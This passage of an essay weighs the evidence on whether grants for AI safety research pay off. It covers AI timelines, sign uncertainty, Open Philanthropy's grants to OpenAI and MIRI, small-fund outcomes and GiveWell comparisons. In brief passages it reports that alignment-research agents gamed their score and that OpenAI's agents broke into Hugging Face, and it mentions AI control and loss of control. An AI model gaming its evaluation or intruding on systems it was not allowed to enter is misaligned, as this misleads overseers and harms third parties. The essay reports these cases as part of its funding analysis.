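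Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate is 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

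Christiano (2026), an alignment researcher, was less sure about the date. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years.

Other experts expect to wait much longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 percent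 figures gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so most five-year grants would have time to produce results.

Neither group's record settles the matter. The expert panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. On the other side, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later; people in these two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what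 the scores mean.

A donor who can't choose between these forecasts can work out how much a delay would matter. Suppose a researcher on ordinary terms makes one useful finding a year, and the same researcher on HHMI's terms makes one a year for four years and two a year after that.

| Years until the findings are needed | Ordinary terms | HHMI's terms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 findings | 4 findings | None |
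| 6 | 6 findings | 8 findings | 33% |
| 10 | 10 findings | 16 findings | 60% |

Under short deadlines, generous terms aren't harmful in themselves, but the donor pays extra for an improvement that comes too late. AI research can show results faster than biology, though, since many experiments need only computers. Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood came eight months before OpenAI needed outside investigators. But Redwood was already established, and a newcomer with an untested idea would probably take longer to become useful.

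### Whether AI can speed up alignment research

If AI is speeding up AI development, it may speed up alignment research too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can help alignment researchers as they already help develop their successors. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agents in Anthropic's experiment beat human researchers by a wide margin. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap the task measured, but also found ways to game the score.

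That is encouraging for problems with a reliable score. A funder could pay for agents to try hundreds of ideas in weeks and accept that nearly all of them will fail. But some of the most important alignment problems concern systems whose work people can't reliably judge. On those problems, agents could exploit a flawed score and produce convincing results that don't improve safety.

Whether alignment is solved in time depends on how much it speeds up compared with the rest of AI research. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous systems are six years away and a solution is five. If AI doubles the speed of both, the solution takes two and a half years and arrives six months before the danger. If AI doubles the speed of other AI research but makes alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, the solution takes three years and four months and arrives four months too late. METR's estimate concerns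 well-defined tasks, and alignment has fewer of those, so a donor shouldn't assume that AI assistance will cancel out the shorter deadline.

### Grants that make things worse

When a biology grant fails, the funder usually loses its money and gets a few papers that hardly anyone reads. A failed AI safety grant may do harm, for example by giving companies a technique that makes their models more capable or by leading a government to adopt a bad law. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objected to the popular comparison between searching for great charities and prospecting for gold because it is "impossible to find a negative amount of gold".

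Coefficient Giving recognised this problem when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written around the end of 2020, explained that the funder often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, but it might also let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI development might make politics less hostile by raising economic growth, or leave too little time to make AI safe.

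Such sign uncertainty can greatly reduce or eliminate a grant's expected value. Suppose a grant has a 5 percent chance of gaining 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 5 units. If it also has a 2 percent chance of losing 100 units, its expected value falls to 3. If the chances of gain and loss are equal, its expected value is zero, and so is that of a portfolio of 1,000 such grants.

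The possibility of harm is a problem for hits-based giving, since one harmful grant can cancel a great success. A funder would also struggle to learn from experience whether its grants did more good than harm. Even if it knew every outcome exactly, it would need about 300 grants to distinguish a portfolio that averages 3 units of value per grant from one that averages zero.

Open Philanthropy responded by funding research into which policy goals would help, and by backing goals it had come to think were beneficial, such as better ways of gaining confidence in advanced AI systems. It also funded training and careers. These choices reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, since a well-trained official can still pursue a harmful policy.

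Scientific research can also do harm, as when biologists create dangerous viruses, and the risk of harm varies within AI safety. Open Philanthropy met sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a grant would help or harm) less often in technical alignment than in policy. A donor has less reason to worry about doing harm when funding a mathematical study of alignment than when funding a lobbying campaign or an AI company.

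### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy did fund an AI company in March 2017, though OpenAI was then a nonprofit. OpenAI had approached it about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed something much broader and recommended $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member.

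Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. It also found it hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and thought a relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more possible futures than any single line of research. It described the general approach as investing a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact.

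Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy would review the grant informally each year, asking among other things whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close ties to people at OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

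Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counting it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it must have been getting a respected safety funder's endorsement instead. Such an endorsement could do harm even if the money had no effect, for instance by drawing safety-minded people into work that made AI more powerful.

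Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and the company replaced most of the directors.

Critics took this as proof that the board seat had given little real control. One defender replied that Altman might well have stayed out, and that the critics would then probably not have found the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Others thought the grant was reasonable and the real mistake was failing to keep a strong safety presence on the board. Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but rejected the view that OpenAI had been a force for harm. He thought another company in its place would probably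 have cared less about the risks.

The grant's effect is also disputed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, a commenter who had gone over the history with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The commenter thought it would probably have raised money and created its for-profit arm somewhat earlier than 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's move toward commercial work.

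Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1 percent chance per draw of an impressive model. If OpenAI could already pay for 100 draws, another $30 million would have raised its chance of success from 63 to 73 percent. If it could already pay for 500, the chance would have risen only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent. OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, which suggests the second case is closer, if OpenAI could have collected the money.

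The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had used the board seat to make room for safety and governance concerns and to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. But the commenter warned that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, and wasn't sure how much could legally be made public. So outsiders still largely can't answer the most important question in the funder's own review plan, which is whether the partnership changed anything. More than nine years after the grant, well-informed people still disagree about whether it did good or harm. By contrast, critics of the HHMI study doubted the size of the programme's benefit but didn't suggest that it had set biology back.

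### No agreed measure of success

The HHMI study could count highly cited papers, and a health funder can eventually point to drugs or prizes. These measures are imperfect, but biologists broadly agree that a new treatment that cures people is a success. Alignment researchers have no equally accepted measure of success. They can test whether a model lies or gives dangerous instructions, but a model that passes today's tests may behave differently when it is more capable or has more opportunity to do harm.

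Researchers even disagree about whether some successful work is useful. Redwood specialises in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they have bad aims. Some grantmakers think this approach can't contain superintelligent systems and could backfire. Some also worry that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, will help companies make models more powerful before it helps anyone make them safe. Funders could therefore disagree about whether a widely cited paper in either area did good or harm.

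Counting highly cited papers could therefore reward the wrong work. Suppose a new kind of grant raises a group's output of highly cited alignment papers from 10 to 20, and one in ten of the earlier papers made dangerous systems safer. If the extra papers are like the earlier ones, the grant has produced one more useful result. But the count would also reach 20 if the extra papers were cited because they help companies build better products, and then the grant would have produced no extra safety benefit and might have done harm.

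Biology has this weakness too when judging any single paper. Nobody can be sure that a paper in the top 1 percent by citations improved anyone's health, and the research behind a cure may look unremarkable for decades. But over those decades medicine also collects records of who lived and who died, which can correct mistaken enthusiasm. If an alignment failure could be irreversible, AI safety researchers may not get a comparable correction in time to use it.

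Until better tests exist, a funder may know that a grantee solved its chosen problem but not how much safer the world has become as a result. Paying for such tests may be one of the more useful things a donor can do. They would also make it easier to use AI agents, which do best on problems with a clear score.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

In 2016 philanthropists could assume that little alignment research would happen without them. AI companies now have strong commercial reasons to do some of it, since customers want models that follow instructions and don't deceive them. Anthropic uses its own models and staff to study alignment, and OpenAI contributes to outside research through the UK government's Alignment Project. A donor who funds similar work may be paying for research that a company would soon have funded anyway.

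Suppose a $10 million grant pays for research on making models less deceptive, and a company would have paid for 80 percent of that research a year later. The grant has added $2 million of research and brought the other $8 million forward by a year. If the deadline is short, that year could be valuable.

Science funders face a milder version of this problem. About half of the research proposed by rejected Pioneer Award applicants probably went ahead anyway. AI safety is unusual in that the companies creating the risk also employ many of the researchers, own the most advanced models and decide what outsiders may see.

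That makes independent work hard to replace with company research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, according to Stan. OpenAI could have investigated by itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the results. Defending the arrangement, Berger said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and added that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff. The argument is a good one, though Berger has an interest in it as Redwood's funder.

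Independent funding doesn't guarantee independent access, however. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. That is much better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR on points they can't check.

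Donors may also add a lot by helping people and organisations get started. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that funders such as Coefficient Giving had a strong record of doing this where it wouldn't otherwise have happened. Hazell is a grantmaker judging the profession's own work, but the claim is more plausible for a new watchdog than for research that every large AI company wants.

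### Which lessons carry over

Manso's argument for tolerating failure also applies outside biology. An alignment researcher who expects to lose a grant after one bad year has the same reason as a biologist to choose a low-risk project. Longer grants should also help researchers whose ideas need several years, as long as the donor thinks there is a good chance that enough time remains. A donor who expects decisive developments in 2027 has little reason to pay more for improvements that take years, but one who expects them around 2050 can follow HHMI's example fairly closely.

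A safety funder's tolerance for failure needs a limit that HHMI hardly had to consider, because the funder must be able to stop work that turns out to be dangerous. It could promise to keep funding a project if the method doesn't work, but reserve the right to stop if the research mainly makes AI more capable. Grantees would then know that they wouldn't lose their funding over an honest failure.

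Rates of return from science funding don't carry over to AI safety. A donor can't use HHMI's 97 percent improvement in top papers, or the ERC's finding that one project in five was a breakthrough, to estimate how much safer a similar programme would make AI. The grant discussed earlier, with a 5 percent chance of gaining 100 units, has an expected benefit of 5 units. If there is a 40 percent chance that its results will come too late, that falls to 3. If companies would have produced a third of that benefit anyway, it falls to 2. A 2 percent chance of losing 100 units then reduces it to zero, assuming that the harm could come at any time and wouldn't have happened without the grant. With a 10 percent chance of success instead of 5, the same grant would still be worth 2 units. A donor can't learn from the history of science funding whether 5 or 10 percent is closer to the truth.

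## What AI safety grants have produced

Donors can't borrow a success rate from biology, and the record of AI safety grants doesn't provide one either, because nobody has measured whether the work has made a catastrophe less likely. Funders have made hundreds of these grants, and the grantees have published papers, made videos and trained new researchers. AI companies and other researchers have used some of this work.

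Most of the public evidence concerns what grantees produced, and much of it comes from people who gave or received the money.

### Twenty-three early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes small grants to individuals and new projects, many of them in AI safety. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) followed up the grants made in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the grantees got the money. The April round was much larger. It gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to *April 2019* (Habryka, 2019).

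Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then judged largely on his own how each project had turned out. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
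| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent), which received 41 percent of the money, met or beat expectations. The true rate could be as low as 39 percent of grants, if the six with very little information and the five Sempere left out all failed, or as high as 79 percent, if they all succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up with some of these grantees, he found that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

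He put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent and found it disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The figures don't show whether it was, because they compare each project with what he thought people had expected of it. A modest project that went slightly better than planned counts the same as one that changed the field. A donor looking for hits needs to know how good the best grant was, which the rating "more successful than expected" doesn't measure.

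One of the six grants in that category, $39,000 from the fund to Robert Miles for videos about alignment, shows the difficulty. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view, which seemed very cheap. But he couldn't tell whether the viewers would become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which he said was what mattered.

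Not all the grants were for AI safety. One provided $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow for effective altruists and people interested in rationality. The centre's organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

He also noticed that people who had already done similar work did much better than people who hadn't. That fits HHMI's habit of backing scientists with strong records, but a funder that requires earlier work will favour people who can afford to start out unpaid.

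Sempere published his reasoning for only two of the 23 grants. He kept the rest private because a public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his verdict might be wrong. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, who found it at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

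### What the fund says about its later grants

The fund has since become much bigger. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each, and accepted 37 percent of applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Over the following 11 months, it made another 141 grants worth $5.36 million and accepted only 19 percent of applications (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues). Sempere's 23 grants came before all 468 of these and were about a twentieth as numerous.

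The fund's reports contain long explanations of why its managers liked some of the projects, but much less about how the projects turned out. Fifty-two of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

Managers who did look back on their grants were often unsure of their value. The fund gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The manager responsible had doubts when making the grant in early 2022 but later felt very good about it. By June 2023 the manager was "more confused" about its value, although the team worked fast and many people liked the site. Funding had become scarcer, so $200,000 looked like a bigger sacrifice.

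Another manager thought several grants to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, despite strongly disagreeing with Turner's research direction. Turner had found more of interest in an unpromising area than the manager expected. This is a sensible reason to back a researcher, but it means the fund can count a grant among its best while doubting that the work will do much to solve alignment.

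Managers sometimes allowed for what would have happened without the money. The company Conjecture asked for $72,827 to hold a workshop for Japanese AI researchers and alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. The manager treated the grant as a quarter as cost-effective as it looked, partly because Conjecture might have paid for the workshop itself and spent the fund's money on something less useful, and partly because of doubts about the company's leadership. Conjecture later told the fund that some of the Japanese guests were thinking of starting an alignment organisation.

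One of the fund's managers has also said that, judging by grantees' progress reports, speculative advocacy projects rarely succeeded, though the fund had made few such grants. The manager wanted more public reviews of past grants, and said the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results.

*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists the fund among the next priorities for re-evaluation. Giving What We Can (GWWC) last evaluated the fund in 2023, when it looked at how well the fund chose grants. The evaluators had conflicts of interest, little expertise of their own and limited access to information, partly because the fund hadn't been set up with evaluation in mind.

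### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The best-documented case is a series of grants from Open Philanthropy to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI began writing about the dangers of advanced AI in the early 2000s and turned to full-time technical research in 2013.

| Year | Amount | Period | What decided the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A long and mostly sceptical review, set against other reasons to give |
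| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | One very favourable outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | A committee's combined judgements |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | The same committee's combined judgements |

The grants total $14.6 million. About $1.5 million of the last one came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave through Open Philanthropy.

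The first grant followed an unusually careful investigation. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Most were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided the papers among themselves, and eight outside academics wrote reviews. A programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

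They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other work they might support. Taken together, the papers looked like what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper did impress its outside reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

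MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, a cool reception was weak evidence against the research, but a funder also had no practical way to judge the quality of the work from the papers. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic.

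The advisers agreed most strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The strongest AI systems have since come from deep learning, so this doubt looks well founded.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but still gave it $500,000. It knew it might be wrong about the research, and thought MIRI would bring new people and unusual ideas into the field. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and to pay for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. Even after a hundred hours of reading and input from a dozen reviewers, Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

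It did set a condition. Without a stronger case for the research, it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years.

Instead, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant the next year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the grant mainly to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Although the other advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, it now had more reason to believe that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

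Open Philanthropy gave one distinguished enthusiast more weight than several doubters, which is a very pure form of hits-based reasoning. Wang's conference data suggest that this is usually a poor guide but don't rule out rare exceptions, and Open Philanthropy was betting that this case was one of them.

Open Philanthropy explained its 2019 and 2020 grants in only a few sentences, saying that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee chose the amount. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. Open Philanthropy's annual support had grown nearly ninefold since 2016, though its published reasons had barely changed.

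By then most of MIRI's effort was going into research that outsiders couldn't read. In 2017 it had begun looking for a new foundation for building AI systems that would be easier to align than those built by ordinary machine learning, and it kept this work secret by default. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Four months later, in April 2020, it announced the largest grant it had received.

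In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares couldn't tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

The 2016 reviewers assessed a different line of research from the secret project, so the project's failure doesn't show that they were right. The project hadn't started when they read MIRI's papers, and MIRI continued some of the older work after scaling the project back. The failure is relevant to Open Philanthropy's later decisions, since most of the money came after the project began.

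One failure does not show that the grants were bad bets, since long shots usually fail. MIRI also deserves some credit for ending the project. Soares gave it up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left, and a donor worried about short deadlines would want him to stop for that reason. But because nobody could say why the project had failed, other researchers learned much less from it than they might have.

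In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal view of its work that differed sharply from the outside reviewers' assessments. The employee called the older research a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency, and thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, though it came to essentially nothing. When a donor asked for a list of recent outputs and their costs, the employee answered that MIRI publishes some of this but mostly wants donors who accept many failures in return for an occasional large success.

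According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky now think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence.

### Evidence that anyone used the work

An AI company's use of grant-funded work is better evidence of its value than a list of papers, because someone outside the grant has to decide that the work is worth having. The clearest case is Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI wanted Redwood's help despite having plenty of money and staff. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI's next system was any safer.

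Evidence about smaller grantees is thinner. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study how a certain kind of neural network makes decisions, and Anthropic later mentioned him in one of its updates. The mention shows that somebody at the company noticed him, but not that the company changed anything as a result.

Some of the best examples come from Manifund, which gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to spend on projects they choose. In 2023 four of these "regrantors" gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, counts the grant as one of the programme's successes. The team founded an organisation called Timaeus, published many papers and gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The talks, like the mention of Bloom, are better evidence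 that people were interested in the work than that they used it.

Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money, and that Manifund mainly helped it start several months sooner. Hoogland agreed that the grant had saved several months, and also thought Manifund's public backing had played a significant part in persuading later funders. If so, the later grants may partly reflect Manifund's first decision, and are not fully independent evidence that the research was good.

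Ethan Perez, a safety researcher and regrantor, gave $100,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for superintelligent AI. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, Perez wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on Perez's own research and had suggested several new areas to study. This statement deserves less suspicion than most donor testimonials because Perez had a limited budget and could have given the money to someone else, and because it is specific about who used the work and what changed.

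### What small funders report

Richardson works for Manifund and calls the review "low-confidence hot takes". It covers some grants that fitted the programme less well, and describes in detail three successes that received about $189,000 from regrantors. By mid-2026 Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, so the three account for less than 2 percent of the projects and less than 4 percent of the money. Since Richardson picked them because they went well, they are not evidence of how often regrants succeed.

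The other two successes were ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, and a survey of AI safety research by Gavin Leech. ChinaTalk received $37,000, and its readership later grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. It covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western commentators noticed it. Leech's survey came out as planned but received about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's edition. One of the two regrantors who paid for it was less sure than Richardson that the grant was a good one.

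Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* tries to cover every grant in two rounds, including those that produced nothing. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, asked all the grantees what had happened and published their answers with his own comments. Most of the projects had nothing to do with AI. Of the first 24 grantees listed, six sent no update that year, and another asked him to keep the details private. Some grantees may have missed the request because it went to spam. One researcher found the project harder than expected and returned the money.

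The grantees assessed their own results, and it isn't always clear what the grant should get credit for. One team received money for software to check the designs of drug trials. The team switched to AI safety after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and two of its members worked for a time at Anthropic on research into how neural networks work internally. Alexander was pleased about the switch, although he wondered what the original project might have achieved. Any benefit to AI safety was unintended, and the grant deserves no credit for it if the two would have gone into the field anyway.

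The results of two other grants are easier to describe. One was meant to help an unnamed researcher interview for professorships. The researcher was later appointed at a good university and now leads work on AI safety there. The other, an exploratory grant to an Australian lobbyist, led to Good Ancestors, an organisation that works on biosecurity and AI policy. Both grantees achieved what they had hoped to, but we don't know how much safer their work has made anyone.

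Alexander complained of the same difficulty in a simpler case. One grant paid for a survey about trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, and it led to a published paper, which he praised. He assumed the paper would make such trials more likely, but the effect was hard to measure even though he knew exactly what the grant had produced.

### Training new researchers

Funders often defend training by saying that people remain useful even if their first projects fail. The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs promising newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022 for an eight-week course. MATS grew from seven mentors to 15 within about a year. The fund reported that most participants liked the programme and that many later received grants to work independently or continued working with the same mentor.

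Those later grants often came from the Long-Term Future Fund. Its list for the 16 months to April 2023 includes at least seven grants, worth about $461,000 in total, that continued work from MATS or followed directly from it. These may all have been good grants, but when a funder pays for training and then gives the graduates grants, the number of graduates with grants partly measures the funder's confidence in its earlier choice. A job offer from an employer with no stake in the programme would be better evidence of the training's value.

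Readers asked the fund what share of the people it had paid to learn new skills were doing useful work several years later. The fund had published no figures. Its managers said that quick internal checks suggested the grants were often useful, and that they planned a fuller review with outside help. They added that they had been making large numbers of these grants for only a few years.

Even a high figure would need a comparison, because MATS chooses capable people who already want to work on alignment, and some of them would have done so without it. Suppose a programme costs $20,000 per person and 70 of its 100 graduates go into AI safety, but so do 50 of 100 similar applicants it narrowly rejected. The programme has then added 20 researchers at $100,000 each, rather than the $29,000 each you would get by counting all 70.

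MATS could probably make this comparison, because it has generally had many more qualified applicants than places. The fund's account covers only what happened to people who took part. Following accepted and rejected applicants for a few years would cost little compared with the training. It would also show whether rejection drives people out of the field, as it may have driven some European scientists towards safer research. If it does, a programme's effect on the people it accepts would overstate its effect on the field.

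### Research, advocacy and written rules

Some critics think AI safety funders fund the wrong work. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress, shut down in 2025 after five safety funders declined to support it. Its director argued that funders favour research because most of them have research backgrounds. By the director's count, US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and the funders' teams had about four people with academic habits of thought for every one with political experience. Plenty of good proposals already existed, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills or persuading politicians to vote for them.

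The director, who had lost funding, had an obvious interest in the argument. The ratio also doesn't show that advocacy is worth more than research. If ten good proposals are waiting for a sponsor, another lobbyist may well do more good than another researcher. But lobbying for a bad law could do more harm than publishing a paper nobody reads.

The funders gave different reasons for saying no. Open Philanthropy thought well of the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It also said money for lobbying was especially scarce, partly because such donations get less favourable tax treatment. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the group was blurring the distinction between the risk of human extinction and more ordinary AI failures to gain influence. The director denied this and cited three recent articles in which the group had been explicit about extinction.

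The director also complained, more generally, that none of the five funders scored applications against written rules. The director had helped run grant competitions for homeless services, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for housing people, raising their incomes or enrolling them in health insurance. The AI safety funders sent the group a few paragraphs or a standard rejection. The group never learned what they thought it should achieve with $2 million, so it couldn't plan to achieve it. The director suggested spending about half a percent of grant money on designing and explaining better rules.

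The disagreement is partly about how much structure is enough. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of things it considers, such as an applicant's record and judgement, but weighs them as a whole. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add their own scores, and the fund approves it if the average meets a pass mark. That mark was 2.9 when the fund described the system, up from between 2 and 2.5 earlier. But each score is a single overall judgement, so an applicant can't tell what would raise it.

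Grantmakers defended judging applications informally. One feared that applicants would pursue whatever formal criteria rewarded, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Another doubted that any well-run fund had formal criteria, and said that the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately employs people with different principles. A third had once hoped to compare grants by how many millionths of the risk of catastrophe each would remove, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement.

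The second defence is weak, because many ordinary foundations publish scoring rules. The first is stronger for AI safety than for homeless services. A shelter that finds beds for more people has done much of what its funder wants, whatever its strategy, while a safety group may hold more meetings or publish more papers without achieving anything. The director's answer was to score quality as well as quantity, and to let funders overrule the score if they explained why in writing.

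Apart from that exception, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A funder couldn't use written rules to determine whether research or advocacy does more to prevent a catastrophe, and a badly chosen rule could make a guess look like a measurement. But written rules would make it harder to change the reasons for a grant without noticing. Open Philanthropy came close to having such a rule in 2016, when it wrote that it would need a stronger case before continuing to support MIRI. In 2017 it published the evidence that changed its mind. For the two later grants, worth more than $10 million, it published the committee's figure but not the reasoning behind it.

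## What near-term alternatives achieve for the same money

A donor who turns down an alignment grant can instead fund programmes with an estimated cost per life saved. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates the average for grants that GiveWell directed to four programmes between 2022 and 2024.

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $100 million |
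|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 28,600 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 25,000 |
| Cash for parents who get infants vaccinated | $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 | 22,200 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 18,200 |

### From a trial to a cost per life

GiveWell estimates a programme's cost per life saved by combining what it costs, how many people it reaches, how many of them would otherwise have died, and what share of those deaths it probably prevents. The last figure comes largely from randomised trials.

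Seasonal malaria medicine, which young children take during the months when malaria is most common, is a simple example. GiveWell (2023) estimated that saving a life with it in Nigeria cost about $3,000. A month's treatment cost $1.37 and the average child received 4.4 monthly treatments, so protecting one child for a season cost about $6. At that price, $3,000 would protect about 500 children, and the estimate implies that the medicine would save one of their lives. That would be true if, for example, malaria killed one in 375 untreated children and the medicine prevented three-quarters of those deaths.

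The result varies from place to place. For a $57 million grant in Burkina Faso, GiveWell expected each course to cost $7.92, more than in the Nigerian example. But it also expected to save one life for every 395 courses instead of every 500, so the cost per life was similar, at $3,132.

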